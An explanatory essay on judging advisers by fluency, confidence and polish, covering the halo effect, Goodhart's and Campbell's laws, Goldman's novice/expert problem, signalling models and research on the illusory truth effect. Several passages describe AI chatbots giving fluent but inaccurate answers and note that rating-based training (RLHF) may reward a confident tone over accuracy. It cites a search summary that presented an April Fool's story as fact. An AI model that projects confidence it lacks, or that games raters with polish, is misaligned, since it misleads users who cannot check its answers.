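# Judging competence by fluency, confidence and polish: Goodhart's law and trust in human and AI advisers

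## What does it mean to judge competence by fluency, confidence and polish?

People who take expert advice usually cannot check it, so they judge the adviser by how smoothly she speaks, how sure she sounds and how good her documents look. Suppose a patient who has had back pain for months sees two doctors. Dr Allen says at once, in complete sentences, that a disc is pressing on a nerve and surgery will fix it, and she hands over a printed sheet with a coloured diagram. Dr Brook stops twice to think, says that strained muscles are a more likely cause though she could be wrong, and draws six weeks of exercises on the back of an envelope. The patient cannot read the scan, and if she has the surgery and the pain fades, she will never learn whether the exercises would have worked as well. She has to choose mostly by how the two doctors explained themselves.

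Whether a patient should judge doctors by their manner depends on how often manner and knowledge occur together. That can change, especially when doctors start to gain patients or pay because of their manner. AI chatbots raise the same problem, since they write smoothly on almost any subject. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people handle "hallucinations", the plausible but inaccurate answers that such systems sometimes give, in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They point out that a hallucinated answer can be as fluent, confident and coherent as a correct one.

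### The basic terms

Competence is how reliably a person or system answers a given kind of question correctly. It does not carry over from one kind of question to another, so a surgeon who is right about spinal discs nineteen times in twenty may know little about sleeping pills. A patient cannot observe competence, but she can observe cues, which are features, such as a sure tone, from which people infer something hidden. When she lets a cue stand in for competence and chooses by it, she is using it as a proxy. Formal measures, such as an exam grade or a clinic's average patient rating, can also serve as proxies.

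How good a proxy is depends on its diagnostic value, which is how much more often competent advisers show the cue than incompetent ones do. Suppose 80 in 100 competent doctors explain things smoothly, and 40 in 100 incompetent doctors do (the figures are invented). Smooth explanation is then twice as common among competent doctors, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ratio were 1, a patient would learn nothing about a doctor's competence from a smooth explanation. Diagnostic value doesn't determine a cue's influence, since people may all be swayed by a cue with a ratio of 1 and overlook one with a ratio of 10.

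Fluency can mean two things that are easy to confuse. Speech or writing has fluency of delivery when it is smooth, well formed and unhesitating. Processing fluency is the reader's or listener's feeling of ease in taking something in. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Dr Allen could deliver a flawless paragraph of anatomical Latin that her patient struggles to follow, while a patient might easily understand Dr Brook's halting account in plain words. A cleaner typeface also makes a sentence easier to read without changing its words.

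Expressed confidence is how sure an adviser sounds or says she is, which may differ from how sure she actually is. Dr Allen may think surgery has a six-in-ten chance of helping and still say that it will work, while Dr Brook may be nearly certain about the muscles and hedge out of habit. Psychologists call it the "confidence heuristic" when people treat the more confident adviser as the better informed. This helps people only to the extent that advisers are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a calibrated doctor says she is 80 per cent sure, she is right about 80 per cent of the time. A doctor can be poorly calibrated because she misjudges her own knowledge, or because she judges it well and then overstates it.

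The same gap exists in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers can estimate a model's internal confidence separately from the wording of its answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which matching the wording to this internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

Polish is care in presentation, including layout, grammar, structure and professional vocabulary. The adviser can have had very little to do with it. Dr Allen's diagram shows that somebody took trouble to explain back pain, but the clinic may have bought the sheet from a printer.

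### The halo effect

A patient who likes Dr Allen's way of speaking may go on to credit her with honesty, kindness and a steady hand. This is the halo effect, in which one good trait influences how we judge the others. Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who named it in 1920, asked army officers to rate their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. For one set of three raters, ratings of physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). Some correlation would be unsurprising, since fit men may well make somewhat better leaders, but Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too even. It looked as if each officer had formed a single opinion of the man and used it for every rating.

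Drawing an inference from a specific cue is narrower than the halo effect. When Dr Allen explains a patient's back pain without hesitating, the patient may infer that she probably knows about backs, because a doctor who has treated many of them would have an explanation ready. This inference links one cue to one quality, and it may be wrong, but it can be tested. An experimenter can distinguish it from a halo effect by removing the hesitations from a recorded explanation and asking listeners to rate the speaker on several traits. If ratings of medical knowledge rise but ratings of generosity don't, the listeners are drawing a specific inference. If generosity ratings rise just as much, a halo effect is the better explanation.

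The contrast is clearest when the good trait has no plausible bearing on the quality being judged. In 1974 Landy and Sigall had sixty male students mark essays, some with a photograph of the supposed author, an attractive or an unattractive woman, and some with no photograph. On a nine-point scale, the well-written essay averaged 6.7 with the attractive photograph, 6.6 with none and 5.9 with the unattractive one. Nearly all of that gap is a penalty for the unattractive author, which the markers imposed even though they had the essay in front of them. Fluent speech is a harder case than a face because it has some connection to knowing a subject. An observer can't tell whether someone who relies on it is reasoning soundly or has just been charmed.

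### Trust, checking and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, while reliance is acting on the advice. The patient may distrust Dr Allen but have the surgery anyway because Dr Brook's waiting list is long. Or she may trust Dr Allen completely and still ask for a second opinion. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong.

Checking comes between the two, and studies often leave it out. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Within verification, they also separate checking an answer from finding the error in it. Their table covers 18 studies, most of them about advice or answers from AI. All 18 examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. In much of this research, then, the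 only evidence that people became more sceptical or checked more is a drop in reliance.

The distinction matters in practice because an intervention can change people's general attitude to AI without changing how much its claims influence them. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods. A survey that finds the public wary of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people are wary when they use one. The review also draws on research in which people seldom considered whether a statement was true unless prompted. The patient is in a similar position, because she came to get rid of a pain and assessing her doctors is at most a side task.

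### Goodhart's law

So far the doctors have behaved as they would have anyway, but the patient's problem gets harder once the doctors know how she chooses. Economists met a general form of this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks, including the United Kingdom's, began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist and adviser to the Bank of England, acknowledges in his account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures in any case. He found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns came in the very measures the banks had chosen as targets.

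At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". McIntyre (2000) quotes an explanation of why this happens in monetary policy. Financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so business can move out of the assets that the authorities have decided to count.

Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also thinks it contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Goodhart thinks his own law is somewhat broader because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities. They want to report that they have met the targets they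 set, so they may choose not to look too closely when they notice manipulation. A clinic that advertises its patient ratings has a similar reason not to ask how its doctors obtain them.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, made a similar observation about social indicators. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that his version arguably came first. Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where superiors pressed for a high figure, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. In Texarkana,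 private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to particular items on the final test.

Campbell thought that tests might be valuable indicators of achievement under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching. The same reasoning applies to a doctor's manner, which can be decent evidence of knowledge as long as it is a by-product of knowledge.

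The short wording of Goodhart's law dates from the 1990s. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), an anthropologist writing about the audit of British universities, wrote the version most people now know, which Goodhart also quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart the more they are expected to get one.

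Goodhart's 1975 wording described only a tendency, and only in statistics that an authority was using for control. Later versions of the law cover every measure and no longer call the effect a tendency. Manheim and Garrabrant, who split the law into four variants, remark that wide use has perhaps made the term's meaning unclear. The cautious 1975 wording fits cues such as fluency better, because how much value a cue loses depends on how easily people without the underlying quality can produce it, and some of them find a smooth manner harder to produce than others do.

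### Where the pressure comes from

In Goodhart's case, the pressure came from a central bank with an official target. The pressure to sound competent builds up without an official target, through many separate decisions about which doctor to go back to, which applicant to hire and which answer to rate highly. Whenever people choose, pay or train advisers for seeming competent, they push them towards sounding competent, whether or not they also push them towards being competent.

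Some advisers deliberately work on the cues they are judged by. If Dr Allen's clinic ties part of her pay to patient ratings, she may take a course in explaining things without hesitation. Her patients then hear a smoother account of the same medical judgement. Improving a cue without improving the quality people take it to show is called gaming, even when the motive is honest, and she may only want her patients to understand her. If the course takes up evenings she would have spent reading medical journals, her judgement may get slightly worse, which is Campbell's second kind of damage.

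Selection can make smooth speech uninformative even if no doctor changes anything. Suppose a clinic interviews 200 doctors, half of them competent. With the invented figures from earlier, 80 of the 100 competent doctors speak smoothly, as do 40 of the 100 incompetent ones. If the clinic hires all 120 smooth speakers, two thirds of its staff are competent, compared with half of the applicants, so the cue helped the clinic. But it can't help patients tell which of the clinic's doctors are competent, because all of them speak smoothly and the likelihood ratio within the clinic is 1.

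When the clinic selects for fluency and applicants are coached in it, fluency becomes a poor sign of competence for the clinic too. If 90 of the competent applicants and 85 of the incompetent ones have learned to speak smoothly, the clinic will hire 175 doctors, of whom 90, or 51 per cent, are competent. Hiring at random would work almost as well, even though none of the applicants has lied.

In AI systems the pressure can come from training. Developers commonly adjust a language model towards the answers that human raters prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters who cannot check an answer may score smooth and confident ones higher, and training then strengthens smoothness and confidence along with whatever accuracy the raters can detect. This can produce a misleading system even if nobody involved wants one and the system itself has no intentions.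 *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, describes a confident falsehood that nobody intended. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries for search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The episode does not prove that training on ratings caused the confident tone, since a model that had only learned to imitate confident prose could have written the same thing.

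## When is it reasonable to trust a fluent and confident speaker?

Plato described the patient's problem in his dialogue *Gorgias*, written in the fourth century BC. The orator Gorgias boasts that he has visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept a drug or an operation when the doctor could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for a post as physician, the orator would get it. Socrates makes him admit that this works only on people who know nothing about medicine, a group that includes most patients. Gorgias's listeners may have been right to give in, because his brother was a doctor, but the same speech would have persuaded them to accept treatment from a quack.

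In another dialogue, the *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The obvious test, questioning him about health and disease, works only if the questioner knows enough medicine to judge whether the answers are true, and someone who knows that much would hardly need the doctor's advice.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how far a layperson can get without such knowledge. His novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinion in the field that she trusts enough to use. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two approaches. She can try to settle the question herself, or she can try to work out which expert is more reliable. Goldman takes the second approach and compares the novice to a juror, who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness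 was at the scene and has good eyesight. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a patient who lacks her doctor's reasons for a diagnosis may still have her own reasons to think the doctor's are good.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide whether to trust an expert: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

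Credentials are one form of appraisal. Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a kind of agreement, since examiners pass the trainees who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the profession behind it.

Counting the experts on each side is less informative than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Goldman puts the condition in terms of likelihoods. If X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement adds evidence only when

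P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y can fail this test without being a slavish follower. Suppose Dr Allen's junior partner agrees with 80 per cent of her diagnoses when she is right and 80 per cent when she is wrong. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the patient should ignore it. Agreement from a doctor who reads the scan before hearing Dr Allen's opinion is better evidence, since he might catch her mistake. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument.

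An expert's interests are easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, though it does not prove that the companies' researchers were wrong, since a company may prefer to pay for studies of its more promising drugs. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

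Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Relying on them seems to bring back the problem in the *Charmides*, since a person who cannot judge an expert's answers cannot judge her past answers either. Goldman replies that a question can be beyond laypeople at one time and within their reach later. In 2000 hardly anybody could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what will fix it but can tell whether it runs after the repair. An expert who keeps choosing the right remedy out of thousands is probably not guessing. Once laypeople have identified a few experts this way, those experts can vouch for others.

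The method works better for air conditioners than for back pain, which often fades by itself. Goldman adds the proviso that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. To learn anything from Dr Allen's successes, a patient would therefore have to compare them with the outcomes of similar people who had no surgery, and patients rarely have those figures. Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally know experts' track records. Jurors, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look them up.

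### Skill in debate

When the novice has no track record to go on, she may still get to watch the experts argue. Suppose Dr Allen and Dr Brook discuss the case in front of their patient. Dr Allen answers every reason Dr Brook gives for exercises, but Dr Brook doesn't answer Dr Allen's reasons for surgery. The patient can't tell whether Dr Allen's answers are any good. Goldman thinks the patient may still take this pattern, which he calls dialectical superiority, as indirect evidence for Dr Allen. The patient infers that Dr Allen knows more, since that best explains the performance, and is therefore more likely to be right.

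Goldman says he does not mean mere debating skill, and he calls the evidence inconclusive. He trusts speed and smoothness even less. A quick reply may suggest that the expert has already thought the point through, but Goldman grants that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In a footnote, he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever people pay well for it. Goldman's examples are the age of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in Plato's Greece, and courts in which each side hires its own experts.

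The patient cannot distinguish dialectical superiority from debating skill. She sees that Dr Allen replied each time, but a person can learn to do that without learning any medicine. Dr Brook may also have left a point unanswered because it was fair, in which case the patient counts Dr Brook's honesty against her.

This objection weakens Goldman's claim but does not refute it. Debate training makes replies less informative only to the extent that it helps ignorant speakers as much as knowledgeable ones, and how much it helps ignorant speakers depends on the opponent. A well-informed opponent can follow up an empty reply with a harder question, and a speaker who has only rehearsed will run out of answers sooner than one who knows the subject. So a long exchange between two well-prepared specialists is better evidence than a short one, or one in which only one side was coached. A doctor who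 talks without interruption and hands over a printed sheet has not faced this test. Goldman offers no data on how often the side with more replies is right. An experiment could measure this by having specialists and coached non-specialists debate questions with known answers in front of lay judges.

### What a fluent answer is worth

How much should fluency affect a listener's trust when the listener has nothing else to go on? Suppose half of all advisers are competent, and 80 per cent of the competent ones sound fluent, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Like the clinic figures, these are invented, but the gap between the two groups is wider here. Among 100 advisers, they give the following numbers.

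| | Fluent | Not fluent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not competent | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| All | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 55 fluent advisers, 40 are competent, so hearing a fluent answer raises the probability of competence from 50 to about 73 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 80/30 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73 per cent. A halting answer is evidence against competence, since only 10 of the 45 advisers who are not fluent, or 22 per cent, are competent.

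With these figures, a patient who prefers the fluent doctor is reasoning well. But more than a quarter of the fluent advisers are incompetent, so fluency alone is a poor basis for agreeing to an operation if she can find out more.

The result also depends on what share of advisers are competent. If only one in ten contributors to a health forum knows the subject, 1,000 contributors would include 80 who are fluent and competent and 270 who are fluent and incompetent. A fluent contributor would then have a 23 per cent chance of being competent, although fluency has the same likelihood ratio as before.

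Goldman's point about followers also applies to cues. Suppose a confident tone, like fluency, is present in 80 per cent of competent advisers and 30 per cent of the others. If tone and fluency vary independently within each group, an adviser with both has an 88 per cent chance of being competent. If the two always occur together, say because one public speaking course teaches both, the chance stays at 73 per cent, and a listener who counts them as separate evidence will overestimate it.

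### Costly signals and cheap talk

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a cue can remain informative, with a likelihood ratio like the one in the example, even when everyone knows that others use it to choose. In his model, employers can see how much education each applicant has had, but not how able each one is. An able worker produces 2 units and a less able one produces 1, regardless of education. A year of education costs an able applicant half a unit and a less able one a full unit.

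Suppose employers pay 2 to anybody with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else, so the education raises an applicant's wage by 1. It would cost a less able applicant 1.5, so she doesn't get it. It costs an able applicant 0.75, so she does. Employers can now tell the two apart, even though nobody has learned anything useful. Any requirement between one and two years has this effect, because education costs able applicants less. If a year cost both groups the same, either all the applicants would get the education or none would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

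By this reasoning, fluency is good evidence of competence when it is hard to produce without knowledge. Reciting a prepared account of disc surgery takes little knowledge, while answering an unexpected question about this patient's scan takes much more. The patient can therefore learn more from Dr Allen's fluency by interrupting her with questions about the scan.

AI systems may be able to write fluently about a topic as easily without expertise as with it. *Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) describes Andrew Maynard's argument that a person's fluency on a complex topic usually indicates expertise, whereas a language model produces polished prose very easily, whether the content is accurate or nonsense. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the fluency is real but does not indicate expertise as it usually would. The argument is strongest for answers from a single system.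 Fluency might still help users compare systems, if the more accurate ones also happened to write better.

Expressed confidence is different because saying "I'm certain" takes no more effort than saying "I think so", for an expert or anyone else. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that whether such "cheap talk" can still inform a listener depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

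Suppose a patient needs between 0 and 20 sessions of physiotherapy, with every number equally likely, and only the therapist knows how many. The patient wants exactly the number she needs, but the therapist earns a fee for each session and always wants her to have two more than that. The patient can't keep trusting exact figures from the therapist, because if she believed them, the therapist would add two, and once she learned to subtract two, the therapist would add more.

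The patient can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the therapist says either "a few" or "a lot". The patient takes "a few" to mean a need of up to 6 sessions and "a lot" to mean between 6 and 20, and she books the middle of the range, 3 or 13. If she needs exactly 6, the therapist would like her to book 8, which is five away from both 3 and 13, so either message suits the therapist equally well. The therapist prefers 3 when the need is lower and 13 when it is higher, so she has no reason to mislead. The patient could believe an exact figure if the therapist wanted no extra sessions, but should ignore even a vague message if the therapist wanted five or more extra.

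An adviser's confidence is most trustworthy when she gains nothing by exaggerating it. It can also be more trustworthy when clients leave advisers who were confident and wrong, but a patient who sees a surgeon only once can't penalize the surgeon this way. Experiments on the confidence heuristic have examined whether people do punish advisers for misplaced confidence.

### Are people selective, or too easily satisfied?

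A listener who reasoned like this would weigh each cue by how hard it is to fake and by what the speaker stands to gain. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people do something like this all the time, mostly without noticing. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but keep a low-level watch and become more alert when somebody moves oddly. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with a great deal of ordinary trust. Listeners assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they check the content against beliefs that come to mind as they work out what the speaker means.

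At 16 months, children notice when somebody uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and at two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. In experiments where a series of adults gave the same wrong answer, most three-year-olds still relied on what they could see.

Sperber and colleagues also respond to a well-known experiment that seemed to show that people believe first and doubt later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But learning that a Monishna is not a star is of no use to anyone. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements whose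 falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance. This suggests that people check more when they have a reason to care, as a patient does.

However, caring about the answer does not give a patient good cues. Sperber and colleagues report that people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old. They also cite a study in which people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as others did with no time limit (the correlation was .73). This shows that people form impressions quickly, but not whether those impressions are right. They also argue that vigilance works less well for reputations that spread through a large population, because many people pass these on without any knowledge of their own. They call several of their assumptions "rather speculative".

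Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns change far fewer minds than most people think, and that people are, if anything, too hard to persuade.

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) is more worried about trusting what feels clear. People don't have time to investigate everything, so they need some sign that they have thought about a matter enough. Nguyen proposes that they use the feeling of clarity as one such sign, investigating while they are confused and stopping once the matter seems clear. This habit is often sensible, because real understanding does make it easier to sort new facts, connect them and explain them to others. But a false explanation can produce the same sense of ease, and the listener may then stop investigating before finding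 the error.

Dr Allen's account may feel so complete that the patient never asks how many people with a similar scan have no pain. A disc pressing on a nerve explains why bending hurts and why painkillers have failed, and she can repeat the explanation to her family that evening. Nguyen is mainly interested in manipulators, who can make their explanations as satisfying as they like because they don't have to make them accurate. He stresses that explanations can mislead in the same way without bad intent, so Dr Allen may sincerely believe this one.

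Nguyen argues that clear explanations also make a speaker look more expert, because laypeople treat the ability to explain as a sign of knowledge. One of his examples is a university where he had to report his students' learning in standard codes, which fed into scores for the department and then for the whole institution. Staff who used the codes could easily justify what they did, which would especially impress outsiders with little feel for education. The codes made these staff look like competent teachers when they might only have been good at using the codes.

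Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, much as people have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. A patient who applied this to every clear explanation would also lose useful evidence, since competent doctors often explain things well. With the invented figures above, she would be ignoring a cue with a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

The two accounts are similar in one respect. Even vigilant listeners may accept a well-constructed falsehood if they check a claim mainly against the beliefs it brings to mind, because it may bring up only the beliefs that fit. The accounts differ on whether people keep checking once an explanation feels clear. An experimenter could give patients two explanations with the same hidden flaw, one written to feel clearer, and count how many questions they ask and how many patients find the flaw. Nguyen's hypothesis predicts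 fewer questions and more missed flaws with the clearer version, even among people with a strong interest in the right answer. If the difference disappeared once the patients had something at stake, or learned that the doctor would profit from the operation, that would support the vigilance account. The experimenter would also have to test comprehension, because patients who really had understood more would be right to stop sooner.

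Nguyen presents his idea as a plausible hypothesis that connects findings from several fields and needs more empirical work. He accepts that people can change their habits when they see them fail. Engineers learn that a theory of bridge-building is wrong when their bridges fall down, but a mistaken view about morality, or about a complex science that laypeople can't check, produces no such obvious failure. In the research on children, a three-year-old who hears an adult call a ball a shoe can see the mistake and remember who made it. The patient choosing between surgery and exercises gets no such correction, so we can infer little about her choice from evidence that people are selective when errors are visible.

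## Does wording that is easy to take in seem truer and its author abler?

A patient who never finds out whether her doctor was right may believe an explanation partly because it was easy to take in. Psychologists who study processing fluency describe three steps. First, the patient reads Dr Allen's printed sheet with little effort because it has a clean typeface and short sentences, and she feels that ease, probably without thinking about it. Second, she attributes the ease to the explanation, although some of it comes from the typeface. Third, she takes the ease as a sign that the explanation is true or that its author is clever. The second step may fail if she notices the typeface and discounts the ease, and the third may fail if she associates smooth leaflets with advertising and the ease makes her suspicious.

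### Learning what ease means

People seem to learn the last step from experience, because they can also learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, had participants judge statements with obvious answers, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them each time whether they were right. All the true statements appeared in pale colours that were hard to read, and the false ones in stronger colours. Participants then judged statements whose answers they were unlikely to know, without feedback, and called the pale ones true more often. The training also led participants to judge unfamiliar statements more likely to be true than ones they had seen before.

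Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease as a cue that people use to judge truth, which they can't observe directly, because in their experience the two go together. They might well go together, since people mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. If the correct dose of a drug is one tablet a day, a patient will probably hear "one" from several people, while the mistakes are spread over two, three and four.

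This may be why trust in repetition is hard to unlearn. In the first experiment in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, 45 students were trained to reverse the usual tendency to take ease as a sign of truth. The training worked less readily when the false statements were repeated than when they were strongly coloured. In the second experiment, participants who had learned to distrust strong colours did not extend that distrust to repeated statements, contrary to Unkelbach's finding.

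Repetition aside, how easy a statement is to read may be a poor guide to its truth on the questions where a layperson most needs one. In experiments with 712 participants, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but when they didn't know the answer, true statements were no easier to read. So if the patient finds Dr Allen's account easy to take in, she may mainly be learning that it fits what she already thought about backs.

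### Repetition

Researchers have studied repetition more than anything else that makes a statement easy to take in. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino held three sessions, two weeks apart, in which students read sixty plausible statements and rated their confidence that each was true on a seven-point scale. One of the false statements was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies." Twenty statements appeared in every session and the rest in only one. The average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the average for the others stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

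*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect.

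That estimate includes a correction for publication bias, because small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. Ye and colleagues had some concerns about the methods of 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but effects in the more rigorous studies were not significantly different. Results varied a lot between studies, so 0.37 is an average over quite different situations.

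In experiments that Lisa Fazio and three colleagues published in 2015, knowing the right answer protected people from false statements less than psychologists had assumed. Seeing a false statement beforehand, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made it seem truer even to participants who could correctly name the skirt. Fazio's group compared two models of how people judge a statement. In one, people search their memory first and rely on how easy the statement is to take in only if they find nothing. In the other, they rely on ease first and search their memory only when ease doesn't settle the matter. The second model fitted the data better.

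That comparison now looks less reliable. Other researchers revised the memory-first model, partly because falsehoods are harder to recognise than truths, and found that it fitted the existing data about as well as its rival. They then ran two new experiments with 324 people, which included conditions designed to distinguish the models, such as plainly implausible falsehoods. The results favoured the memory-first model.

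The measured effect of repetition is smaller for obvious falsehoods, and there is more than one possible reason. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue from a simulation and an experiment that repetition makes every statement seem truer by a similar amount. This changes the most answers for ambiguous statements, because people are close to the line between "true" and "false", and few answers for statements that nearly everyone is sure are false. The explanation hardly matters to a patient, because the claims she can't judge are the ambiguous ones, where repetition changes the most answers.

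### Legibility, grammar and rhyme

A doctor's manner and documents make things easy to take in without repeating them, so sources of ease other than repetition are closer to the patient's problem, but the evidence for their effect is much weaker. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to see against a white background. People called the easily visible statements true more often than chance, but not the less visible ones. The effect was only 0.13 standard deviations, which by the same calculation as before means 54 per cent instead of 50. Later experiments with colour contrast produced estimates from about 0.1 to more than 1.5. Such a wide range suggests that something other than contrast was affecting the results.

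Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, retested the effect of contrast in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. After combining their results with published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, likewise found that people took longer over statements with complicated syntax but believed them just as much as simpler ones, although repetition increased belief as usual in the same experiments.

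These failures are more informative than most because the reading times confirm that the simpler or clearer statements were easier to process. People were still no more likely to believe them. The difference in ease may have been too small to affect belief. A reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues points out, in the published *Peer Review File* (2026), that a fair comparison of contrast with repetition requires first making sure that both feel equally easy.

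Repetition may also make a statement seem truer for reasons other than ease of reading. According to the "referential" theory, which Ye and colleagues describe as compatible with the fluency account, a repeated statement seems true because the first reading linked the relevant ideas in memory, so that they now fit together. If this explains most of the effect, the large literature on illusory truth provides little evidence about smooth prose. Dr Allen could make patients believe in surgery by mentioning it at every visit, but making the printed advice easier to read might have no effect.

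In a well-known experiment in 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh asked students how accurately some unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. Students rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks", and rhyming sayings scored roughly a point higher on a nine-point scale than their non-rhyming versions. The difference shrank when the experimenters told students to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its claim. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh attribute the difference to rhymes being easier to take in, but a rhyme also makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and people may reasonably suppose that a proverb has lasted because it contains some truth.

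### Judging the author

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) reports that 86 per cent of 110 Stanford undergraduates said they had used complicated language in an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that making writing harder to read instead makes its author seem less intelligent.

In the first experiment, 71 students read an extract from an application to graduate school and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer left some extracts unchanged, replaced every third noun, verb and adjective in others with the longest synonym in a computer thesaurus, and replaced all of them in the rest. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately altered extracts −0.17 and the heavily altered ones −2.1.

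Using a thesaurus can also make sentences worse, so the readers might have been reacting to bad writing. Oppenheimer therefore did the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. That should have damaged the prose too, but readers rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.26. He then tested the effect of changing only the font. Readers rated an essay's author 4.04 for intelligence when it was in an awkward italic font, compared with 4.50 when it was in Times New Roman.

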